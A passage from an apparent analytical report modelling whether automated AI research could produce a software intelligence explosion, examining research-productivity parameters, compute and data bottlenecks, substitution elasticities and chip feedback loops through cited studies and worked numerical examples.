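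They also offer a more hopeful reading of the same history. Researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected large scale, and would have looked for other methods if compute had been constant. We can't tell from history which reading is right, because compute has never stopped growing.

Other omissions suggest that estimates of r are too low. Most cover only pretraining and leave out later training stages and the tools that let a model act on a computer, where much recent progress has taken place. Counting this progress over the same period would raise the numerator of r.

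The ratio of λ to β is easier to estimate than the two exponents separately. Erdil and colleagues tried to estimate them separately from the US productivity data used by Bloom and colleagues, which contain 66 yearly observations. Research effort and technology rose together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that the 66 observations carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones would. The best fit put λ at 1.33 and β at 5.42, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5. The ratio λ/β was much more stable, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, once they excluded the few runs in which more research slowed progress. This matters for AI because the speed of an explosion depends on λ − β, which the data hardly constrain.

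### Would AI researchers follow the human pattern?

Every estimate of λ and β is based on what happened when the number of human researchers grew, usually at modest rates. AI researchers could differ in number, speed and quality, but the equation does not distinguish between the three.

The penalty λ applies to adding researchers, not to speeding them up. Running every researcher twice as fast fits two days' work into one and doubles the flow of discoveries, whereas doubling their number raises it by only 52 per cent when λ is 0.6. If a company could turn all its software gains into speed, growth would accelerate whenever β was below 1, and the example path with β at 0.75, which slowed down, would explode instead. This requires everything else in the research process to speed up too. Eth and Davidson think it might, because better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more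 efficient in the past. But training runs for the leading models can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence on how much such waiting would slow progress.

Better software can also make AI researchers more capable instead of increasing their number. Chan and colleagues derive the condition r > 1 in both cases, but for capability they have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, which they call potentially questionable. They suggest the true effect may be larger, because no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace one genius.

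Figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues allow a rough check. On their scale, 1 per cent better algorithms raise capability by about 6.5 per cent, and each 1 per cent gain in capability is equivalent to having 0.15 to 0.3 per cent more AI researchers. Multiplying the two gives 1 to 2 per cent more effective researchers for 1 per cent better algorithms. In the notation of the farmers example, p is then between 1 and 2, and the condition for acceleration is p × r > 1. At the middle of that range, an r of 0.8 would be enough. The upper end deserves little weight, because the second figure combines two separate studies that used different tasks and older models.

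The number of AI researchers could grow far beyond anything in the data. Economists have tested these models against growth of a few per cent a year, but an explosion would mean growth of 10% a year or more. Researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, however many of them there are, so λ may fall as the workforce grows. Copies of one model may also have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so a million copies might add less than a million people with different training. But the copies might also coordinate better than people do. Estimates from human research can't settle this, because no human field has ever had a million interchangeable researchers.

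### How fast and how far?

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to forecast software progress, assuming that research is fully automated, that r stays constant and that neither compute nor data runs short. Averaging over the three subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so the growth rate rises with S^0.39. They start from today's pace, at which software improvements alone double training efficiency about every 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

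The weak point is the λ of 1.40. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies discoveries by 2.6, the opposite of a parallelisation penalty, and Whitfill and Wu rule out such values in their model. With the same r and a λ of 0.6, the growth rate rises only with S^0.17. A tenfold acceleration then takes three years instead of a year and a half, and software must become about a million times more efficient (about 20 doublings), compared with about 370 times in the original calculation. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing time needed to match the language model GPT-2 on its basic training task fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The original calculation requires a smaller gain than that, while a million-fold gain is roughly equivalent to two such improvements in succession.

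The original calculation also forecasts the tenfold speed-up close to the point where its model breaks down. Adding up all the remaining doublings shows that software would reach infinity after about 19 months, only two months after the tenfold acceleration. However, the calculation leaves out any jump in research labour at the moment of automation, which would make early progress faster.

Chan and colleagues accept that r will eventually drop below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. How far an explosion goes depends on how gradually r falls. Suppose that β rises by 0.05 with every tenfold improvement in software. If λ is 0.6 and β starts at 0.5, β reaches λ after a hundredfold improvement, and progress peaks at only 1.26 times its initial speed, which would be hard to notice. If λ is 1.40 and β starts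 at 1.01, the acceleration lasts for almost eight tenfold improvements, and progress peaks at about 33 times its initial speed. In both cases, r starts between 1.2 and 1.4, a range well within the error of the existing estimates.

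## What happens if experiment compute stays fixed?

Those forecasts assume that extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, which is a strong assumption in AI research. Researchers can seldom tell from theory whether a new method will train a better model, so they test it by training models, and each test uses computing power. A million AI researchers might propose a million improvements in an afternoon, but a company with enough chips to test only a thousand has to choose among them. If choosing tests well can substitute for running more of them, software can keep speeding up its own progress on a fixed stock of chips. Otherwise, progress eventually slows down even when r is well above 1.

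### Where the compute goes

AI companies already use far more compute to find out what works than to train the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Final training runs, which produced released models such as GPT-4.5, took about a tenth of that. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found much the same at two Chinese companies that published their accounts before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million of spending on research compute and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million.

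The remaining compute also covers synthetic data and models that the companies never released, so only part of it went to testing ideas. The figures also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final training run does, so their share of the computation is smaller than their share of the spending.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the automation of AI research, projects how a leading company would divide its compute once AI systems do the research. About 35 per cent goes to experiments, 20 per cent to generating training data, and only 5 to 10 per cent to running the AI researchers. If that is roughly right, the company cannot fix a shortage of experiment compute by reallocating chips. Moving all the chips that run the AI researchers to experiments would raise experiment compute by less than a third.

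### Three cases

Whitfill and Wu combine experiment compute E and cognitive labour L into a single quantity, research effort F:

F = (γ × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The formula divides by zero at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1 it becomes F = E^γ × L^(1−γ), where γ is compute's share. Research effort F replaces the number of researchers in Jones's equation. If AI systems do all the thinking, so that L grows in step with software, while E stays fixed, the long-run outcome depends on σ.

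| How thought and experiments combine | Research effort as AI labour grows | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | Grows in proportion to labour | r > 1 |
| Middle case (σ = 1) | Grows with labour, discounted by labour's share | r × (1−γ) > 1 |
| Complements (σ below 1) | Approaches a ceiling set by E | β < 0 |

If the inputs are complements, Jones's equation behaves as if the number of researchers were constant once research effort nears its ceiling. Growth can then speed up only if each idea makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible because, if it were true, a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

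In the middle case, the answer depends on compute's share. If r is 1.5 and compute's share is 0.3, r times the remaining share of 0.7 is 1.05, and growth accelerates. With a compute share of 0.4, the product is 0.9 and growth slows. The threshold is a compute share of 1 − 1/r, which is a third when r is 1.5 and a sixth when r is 1.2. If the product is only slightly above 1, growth accelerates very slowly. With λ at 0.6, β at 0.4 and a compute share of 0.3, the growth rate rises with S^0.02, so software would have to improve by a factor of about 10^15 before its growth rate doubled.

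The best available figure for compute's share is well above either tipping point. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate that companies spend between 59 and 75 per cent of their research money on compute. If companies buy inputs sensibly in a competitive market, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, so Ho and Whitfill use two thirds as compute's elasticity. An explosion then requires an r above 3, and their range for language models exceeds that only at its top, 3.2.

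### One set of records, two answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. They used records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will respond by using more compute per researcher, and σ measures how strongly it responds. Their baseline estimate is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes thought and compute strong substitutes. At that value, a company uses about six times as much compute per researcher when wages double relative to the price of compute.

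Whitfill and Wu's other version replaces experiment compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, because tests may have to grow with the leading models to stay informative about them. This number is research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run, times a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, the constant is 1,000. In this version, they estimate σ at −0.10 with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, so the estimate amounts to zero, and extra thought without extra experiments would add nothing.

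An invented example shows how the same records can support both answers. Suppose that over some years compute becomes four times cheaper, wages double, a frontier training run grows a hundredfold, and a company ends up with 40 times as much research compute per researcher. Labour has become eight times as expensive relative to compute, and compute per researcher has risen 40-fold, so σ is about 1.8. But a frontier-sized experiment now costs 25 times as much as before. Labour has become 12.5 times cheaper relative to these experiments, and the company runs 60 per cent fewer of them per researcher, so σ is about 0.4.

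Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. The baseline uses better data, but adding the size of training runs to its equation moved the estimate from 2.58 to −0.10, which should not have happened if the baseline equation were correct.

Both versions depend on the same uncertain figure for research compute. Companies don't publish it, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, because the news site The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. A constant ratio makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant too, so the regression measures how companies substitute between researchers and experiments using data in which the number of experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu warn in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

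Epoch AI's work makes the ratio of research to training compute doubtful even for 2024. The press reports behind its estimate give $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI spread the research figure over several years of accounts, and outsiders do not know how it separates the two categories. If everything except final training runs counts as research, OpenAI's research compute was about nine times its training compute rather than a third of it. An error of the same size every year would leave σ unchanged, but a drift in the ratio over the decade would change it.

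The robustness checks are less reassuring than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They report that σ stays above 1 in the baseline and near or below zero in the frontier version, but only the frontier result holds in every check. The baseline σ falls to 0.89, on the complements side of 1, when they calculate the price of compute differently. Restricting the records to 2020 onwards gives 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67. The baseline is therefore compatible with all three cases in the table.

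### How low is the ceiling?

The debate over compute bottlenecks predates these estimates, and people have mostly relied on numbers from other industries. Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval, which estimates σ between labour and capital at 0.7, and argued that a σ this low would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson explains this objection and why he doubts it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

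Davidson starts with the ceiling on research effort. If labour and compute have equal weights and compute stays fixed, an unlimited supply of perfect researchers can raise research effort only by a certain factor. He treats that factor as a limit on the speed of progress, which leaves out the parallelisation penalty. The last column of the table includes the penalty.

| σ | Most that research effort can rise | Most that progress can speed up if λ = 0.6 |
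|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 8 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times | 16 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 64 times |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Economists' estimates of σ for other parts of the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87. Davidson finds a speed limit below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. AI researchers he talked to about what they could do with almost unlimited thought suggested running smaller experiments, stopping hopeless ones early, designing better ones and tuning every part of the software. Most of these options have no equivalent in a washing machine factory. He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. If λ is 0.6, the same intuition about speed would imply a σ of at least 0.89. The argument rests on that intuition, and he allows that a sceptic could accept a low speed limit.

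He also doubts that the manufacturing estimates carry over. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods are closer to 1, perhaps because firms need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs, and fast automated researchers might reorganise their work in weeks. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them more capable. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best.

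In the formula, a better researcher counts as more labour, and adding labour does not raise the ceiling set by fixed experiment compute. Cleverer researchers can exceed that ceiling only if they learn more from each experiment, which has the same effect as giving them more experiments.

Davidson concludes that compute probably won't hold back an explosion in its early stages, because research effort is nearly the same at a σ of 0.83 as at 1 until labour has grown enormously. That is true of the level of effort, but acceleration depends on how much the next 1 per cent of labour adds, and this falls much sooner. With equal weights and a σ of 0.83, 1 per cent more labour raises research effort by 0.5 per cent at the start, by 0.39 per cent once labour has grown tenfold and by 0.20 per cent once it has grown a thousandfold. For progress to be accelerating at those points, r would have to exceed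 2, 2.6 and 5 respectively. Progress could still surge early, which is what Davidson forecasts. He puts the chance of a software explosion at 10 to 40 per cent, and defines it as a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware, which could happen even while progress was slowing down.

### Do better algorithms stretch the chips?

The constant-elasticity formula gives a company's research effort in a single period from its labour and compute in that period. It does not determine how many experiments a fixed stock of chips can run as ideas accumulate, and better software may increase that number.

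Let q measure this effect, so that software 1 per cent better lets fixed chips do the work of q per cent more experiment compute. In the middle case the condition for an explosion becomes

r × (1 − γ + γ × q) > 1

If q is 0, the condition is the same as before. If q is 1, compute's share drops out and r only has to exceed 1. The earlier example that fell short, with r at 1.5 and a compute share of 0.4, meets the condition once q is just over 0.17. With the same r and Ho and Whitfill's share of two thirds, q has to exceed 0.5. The result changes even more when the inputs are complements. Research effort then eventually grows only as fast as the scarcer input, so for any q up to 1 the condition is r × q > 1, and an explosion no longer requires a negative β.

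Much of the disagreement about σ is a disagreement about q. Davidson argues that q is near 1, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at any given level of capability. In the frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model, q is exactly 0, because efficiency gains never raise the number of near-frontier experiments. Suppose a company has 300 units of research compute and trains its best model on 100, so it can run three experiments at full size. Doubling software efficiency raises its research compute to 600 effective units, but it also raises the training run to 200, so the company can still run only three. A value in between is possible if AI researchers become better at extrapolating from smaller experiments. If every tenfold improvement in software let them learn as much from tests half the size, q would be about 0.3.

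Davidson also replies that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed over the past ten years, and it did not. Training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips in that time, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that fit this premise, with training compute growing four- to fivefold a year since 2010, against about 3.3-fold for the stock of chips. But the reply works only if steady measured progress means that researchers kept making discoveries at a steady rate.

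### Algorithms that need large runs

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. An earlier study had estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given performance in pretraining by a factor of 22,000. To account for this gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers, removed one innovation at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most innovations reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together, including the move to the transformer, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, but the improvements overlap. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only part of themselves for each token brings the total to about 76.

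The rest seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the largest training runs of 2023, they estimate a 352-fold advantage for an early transformer. A later correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and data multiplies the gain by 3.7 at that scale, and innovations that help equally at every size multiply it by another 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the transformer and the corrected rule, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

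The extrapolation covers a large range of scale, since the biggest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by 2023 standards. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. They did not experiment on data, and their study ends before the recent advances in reinforcement learning. Even so, modest errors would not remove the contrast between a factor under 100 at small scale and one in the thousands at large scale.

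If they are right, much of the steady software progress of the past decade came from companies using a few discoveries on ever larger runs. Measured progress could then stay steady while discoveries became rarer, which undercuts Davidson's reply. Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger transformers, all of the same design, gains 63 per cent a year when measured against the LSTM and nothing when measured against an ordinary transformer. Growth that comes from larger runs would stop if compute stopped growing.

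An idea that helps only in large runs may look mediocre in small ones, so Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to hold back the discovery of algorithms as well as their use. That would keep q low. But their own method is some evidence against this, because they detected the transformer's growing advantage with models that a university can afford to train. They knew which design to look at, and AI researchers sifting thousands of unproven ideas would not. Still, fitting a trend across several small sizes takes little compute, so careful researchers could test every idea this way.

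The conventional model makes capability C the product of software and training compute, C = S × T. Cunningham and colleagues write their extreme case, in which better software stops helping once its efficiency matches the compute, as

C = min(S, T) × T

Once S passes T, the elasticity of capability to software falls from 1 to 0, and the loop through capability disappears. This is a harder limit than a shortage of experiments, which slows discovery, because even successful research no longer makes the AI more capable.

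If compute stays fixed, researchers may look for methods suited to small runs, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, and the formula may then not apply. Economists call such a shift directed technical change. University laboratories, which have never had much compute, already do some of this work. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is a rough measure of what it has achieved. They find a factor of 76 over eleven years, or about 1.5 a year, which is half the usual figure for pretraining. Whether that is discouraging depends on how much effort went into it. If most researchers were aiming at large scale, 1.5 a year may be a good result for the few who were not.

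### Experiments that trade thought against compute

A company could measure σ by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Ho and Whitfill called for randomised compute budgets in 2025. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues were still asking AI companies for such a trial, though they conceded that it would be expensive. They suggest a cheaper substitute, which is to ask research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Some models leave out experiment compute because good estimates are lacking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and states that it does not describe experiment bottlenecks.

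Several 2026 studies partly address this question by testing AI agents that do research on a budget, and *TasteVal* does so most directly. In its setup, one AI system chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs them. The first system has 120 hours but only 40 hours of compute on a single chip, so its choice of experiments matters a great deal. The benchmark compares AI systems with human experts on this task to measure how much good judgement can achieve with fixed compute. Because it holds compute constant, it cannot show how much extra judgement would replace a given amount of compute.

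*PrimeScientist* (2026) offers some evidence that planning can substitute for research attempts. Its agents use part of their token budget to plan which research directions to pursue. With a million tokens per task, they made 112 attempts over six tasks, 29 per cent fewer than the 158 made by a rival system with the same budget, and their results were comparable or better. Planning and research attempts are therefore not perfect complements, at least for small tasks and agents that had been choosing directions carelessly.

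More resources without better thinking seem to help little. *ResearchGym* (2026) found that agents made most of their gains early and typically stopped improving after about nine hours, because they spent further compute on retries, debugging and near-repeats of earlier experiments. It attributes this partly to agents losing track of their accumulating work, which would be a weakness of current agents rather than a general limit on research. METR's expenditure-horizon study, summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, found that agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model also plateaued, at a few thousand dollars per run. That money paid for both inference and experiments, so we can't tell which of the two ran short.

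A proper trial would also have to vary the inputs much more than a manager normally would. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed, with the two weighted equally.

| Growth in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |

Doubling a team gives almost the same result whether thought and compute are complements or substitutes. With λ at 0.6, the difference in the pace of discovery would be even smaller, and no survey of managers could detect it. With a hundred times as much labour, the three cases give clearly different results. No company can give one team a hundred times as many people as another, but it can do so with AI agents, provided that the agents can put the extra labour to use.

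## Is data an accumulable input or a fixed one?

Data is partly an accumulable input and partly a fixed one, because better AI increases the supply of some kinds but not others. Even a company with unlimited AI researchers and chips would still need data to train its models. Pretraining uses mostly text from the web. Post-training uses smaller sets of worked examples, along with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring rule rewards successful attempts. The tasks, the scoring rule and the software in which the model works make up a reinforcement-learning environment.

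### How each kind of data grows

Text that people have already written comes closest to being a fixed input. People keep writing, but better AI doesn't make them write faster, so AI progress can only raise the share of existing text that is worth training on. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 study on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, a public collection from 2019 held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the makers of such collections were scraping the whole web and training classifiers to predict which pages would most improve a model. Automated researchers could speed up this filtering, but the stock of text is finite, and Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering gives only a one-time boost.

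Companies buy human judgements one at a time, by paying doctors, lawyers and programmers to write questions, answers and explanations of their reasoning. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers of such data, at about $1 billion each, mostly from the large AI companies. Better AI brings in money that buys more of this work, so human judgements are accumulable for a single company, as human researchers are. Worldwide, the supply depends on how many qualified people there are and how many hours they can spare.

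Using a product creates data as a by-product. Every trip by a self-driving car adds to the record of where the car goes wrong, and a better car attracts more passengers, who make more trips. How much a company learns from this data depends on whether it shows if the product worked. When a driver grabs the wheel, the company can tell that the car made a mistake, but it learns almost nothing when someone closes a chat window.

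AI systems also generate data. Synthetic text takes only inference compute to produce, but a model that writes a textbook may add no information it didn't already have. Self-play avoids this problem in games because the rules determine who won, and the result is new information. Programs that check proofs or run code provide new information in the same way for mathematics and programming. Experimental results are data too, but their supply can grow only as fast as the chips or laboratories that produce them.

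| Source | What makes it grow | Side of the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Text people have already written | Human writing; better filtering of a finite stock | Outside |
| Human judgements | Money and the time of qualified people | Outside for the world; partly inside for one company |
| Records of product use | More customers and more tasks | Inside, at the pace of adoption |
| Synthetic text | Better models, inference compute | Inside, if it adds information |
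| Self-play and checkable attempts | Better models, inference compute | Inside |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Programmers, with some help from AI | Partly inside |
| Experimental results | Chips or laboratories | Outside over months, inside over years |

### When capability runs out of data

Data enters the model later than experiment compute does, at the step where software, training compute and data together determine the trained model's capability. A shortage of data therefore weakens the arrow from software to capability in the graph method.

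Take the extreme case, in which the scarcer of effective compute and data sets capability:

C = min(S × T, D)

If training compute T is fixed at 1 and the company has 8 units of data, better software raises capability one for one until S reaches 8, and then adds nothing. In this example, β is 0.6 and a 1 per cent rise in AI capability raises the flow of software improvements by 0.7 per cent. While compute is scarce, the loops have a total strength of 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, and progress accelerates. Once data is scarce, the loop through capability disappears and the total drops to 0.4, unless data also responds to progress. The table shows the growth rate of software after S reaches 8, relative to its initial rate, for three such responses.

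| Software | Data stays at 8 | Data rises 0.5% for each 1% of software | Data rises 1% for each 1% of software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 64 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 1.52 |
| 512 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 1.87 |

In the middle case data is accumulable, yet progress still slows. An accumulable input can remain a bottleneck if it grows too little as software improves. With these numbers, data would have to grow by more than 0.86 per cent for each 1 per cent of software growth to keep progress accelerating.

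Real training is less abrupt. The usual formula for a language model's prediction error is

error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the size of the model, D is the amount of text it learns from, and the other letters are constants. A company that keeps enlarging its model on the same text can shrink A/N^a almost to nothing, but B/D^b stays where it is. Returns to effective compute fade gradually instead of stopping at a wall.

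### Better algorithms or better data?

The formula counts every token equally, although a better algorithm might learn more from each one. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues allowed for this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate of progress that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. In their version, better algorithms multiply a model's effective size, its effective data or both by a factor that grows every year. They fitted the formula to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that nearly all the algorithmic gain came through effective data. Larger models and datasets account for 81 per cent of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, more efficient use of data for 17 per cent, and more efficient use of parameters for 2 per cent.

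If they are right, a fixed stock of text need not hold back progress, because better software gets more out of the text, just as it gets more out of chips. Effective data then rises with S, and the company could stay in the right-hand column of the table. Cunningham and colleagues cite the study as an argument that data will not become a bottleneck.

The result is fragile, however. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, calls the split between data and parameters "pretty weak evidence", because the margins of error are very wide and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shift most of the estimated gain to parameters. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model learned more because its makers chose better text or because it had a better algorithm. Refitting can't solve this problem, because the study measures data by counting tokens.

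Millidge thinks better data accounts for a large part of what forecasters record as algorithmic progress. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model that performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, even though their architecture and training set-up are almost the same. He attributes the difference almost entirely to the training data. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's data includes large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. But Qwen3's datasets are also larger, and training on more text takes more compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. Millidge describes his evidence as "just vibes" and proposes testing the claim by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

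*Pretraining progress is mostly data* comes close to that test. It paired seven public model recipes, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, with seven public text collections from the same years, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12 (3.6 doublings), while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7 (1.9 doublings). Changing both at once cut it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so they must overlap a good deal.

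The runs were tiny by current standards, and the split may well be different at the frontier. Large models have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text, so careful selection probably matters less to them. Many improvements in model design also made large runs possible by keeping training stable across thousands of chips, and a small experiment can't detect that benefit.

Whether this data progress falls inside the boundary depends on what kind of progress it was. The experiment measured extraction and filtering of web text, which is research that AI could automate. The study cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could try different collections and see which work best. Millidge is also referring to the questions, answers and environments that companies bought from people for billions of dollars, and having more AI researchers would not increase the number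 of those people.

Whether data comes from inside or outside the loop could change r considerably. The r of 1 from Cunningham and colleagues rests on a threefold yearly gain in software efficiency. If two thirds of that gain, measured in doublings, came from data from outside the loop, algorithms alone would improve efficiency about 1.4-fold a year, and r would fall to a third. This is a worst case, since the data work measured directly so far is mostly filtering. But an r of one third is far enough below 1 that the source of the data matters as much as the choice among published efficiency estimates.

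### Data as a by-product of production

Growth economists have modeled a different feedback loop, one without researchers. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) divide the economy into tasks that machines or people can do. Each unit of a task that either performs adds one unit to D, the stock of data about that task. Machines' productivity in the task rises with D^η, where η is between 0 and 1. More output produces more data, which makes the machines more productive and raises output again.

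With a fixed stock of machines, the loop is too weak to sustain exponential growth. If machines do every task and η is 0.5, then, ignoring constants, the data stock D grows according to dD/dt = D^0.5. Starting from 1, it quadruples in the first 2 years, again in the next 4, and again in the next 8. In the full model, people also do some of the work, and their share of tasks shrinks slowly, as a power of time.

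The result reverses when some output is also invested in machines. Raising both data and machines by 1 per cent then raises output by 1.5 per cent, and the flows of new data and new machines rise by the same proportion, so data and machines both grow faster. Neither data nor machines alone could make output infinite at a finite date, but Farboodi and colleagues prove that the two together do so in their model, however steeply the returns to data diminish.

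*Data-Driven Automation* assumes that data never goes out of date. *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy* (2021), a growth model in which researchers use data, assumes instead that all data expires every period, but its long-run growth hardly changes when data lasts. Permanence may matter more in *Data-Driven Automation*, which names it as one of the causes of the explosion. That paper also assumes that productivity is inversely related to prediction error, which it calls a substantial assumption, and it does not fit its model to any record of automation.

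On this account, drawing the boundary around AI research leaves out the most important loop, because the data comes from hospitals, law firms and roads. Millidge agrees that data drives progress but is more pessimistic. He argues that if companies need experts to demonstrate every skill, AI still can't learn as people do, and covering all human knowledge this way would be slow and very expensive. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that the need for paid experts may be a "cold start" problem, in which companies need them until AI can do a task at all, and then ordinary production supplies the data.

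Whether the cold start ends depends on how often new tasks appear. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that if new tasks appear slowly, data from similar tasks may be enough to automate them almost at once. If new tasks appear quickly, people keep an advantage on the newest ones and generate the first data about them. New tasks may appear quickly in AI research, since each new method changes the work. People would then remain a source of data even after AI could do everything researchers do today.

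### Can models make data for their successors?

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, shows that model-made data can be very efficient. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT that kept 97 per cent of its capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. The 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT, however, and DistilBERT learned only capabilities BERT already had. Distillation lets a company copy its best model with little extra compute, but copying a model is different from training a better one. Ho sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3, a reasoning model, from the larger GPT-4.5, though outsiders can't confirm it.

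In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues hypothesise that AI will always need data from workers, citing findings that models tend to "collapse" when they train repeatedly on their own output. That would put data outside the boundary of automated AI research. But those findings concern models trained on their own uncorrected output. Where a program can check the answers, a company can discard the wrong ones and train the next model on the rest, so that it learns which guesses were right.

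Checking also makes the supply of data depend on capability. If a model solves one problem in 10,000, then 10,000 attempts produce a single success to learn from. A model that solves one in ten produces 1,000 from the same compute. Millidge gives this as part of the reason reinforcement learning began to work for language models, which had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. Better AI produced more useful training data on the same chips, which is the test for an accumulable input. The gain shrinks once a model solves nearly every problem, because it has little left to learn from them, and the company then needs harder tasks.

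Those tasks come from reinforcement-learning environments, which companies still put a lot of human work into. Millidge describes near-exact replicas of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb, large numbers of recordings of people using them, and programmers who write the environments with some help from AI. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments. Cunningham and colleagues think companies can expand the supply of post-training data more easily than that of web text, and that AI systems could help design future environments. They add that people are only beginning to learn how to build good environments.

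Ho leaves open the possibility that better environments alone could set off a software explosion. He observes that AI capabilities improved in the year before he wrote, although training compute grew little, and he thinks better data is a more likely explanation than algorithms that need large runs. The better data could have come from AI making its own training material, but it could equally have come from companies buying more from people. To tell the two apart, a company could train one copy of a model on environments that people wrote and another on environments that its previous model wrote, with equal compute, and compare the results on tasks that neither set contains.

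## What changes when chips and the wider economy are included?

A company with better AI can earn more money to spend on chips as well as training data. The narrower boundaries treat the stock of chips as fixed, which is reasonable over months. Over years, better AI can lead to better chip designs, more chip factories and higher output to pay for both. Including each of these widens the boundary and makes an explosion more likely, though chips and factories take longer to respond than software does. In the leading model of this wider process, growth explodes once AI does 13 per cent of the tasks that people now do. That threshold depends heavily on one uncertain number, the returns to chip research.

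### Better chips

In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the design work that engineers at chip firms do now. Better designs let the same money buy more computing power, which runs more AI designers. The loop's strength depends on r for chips.

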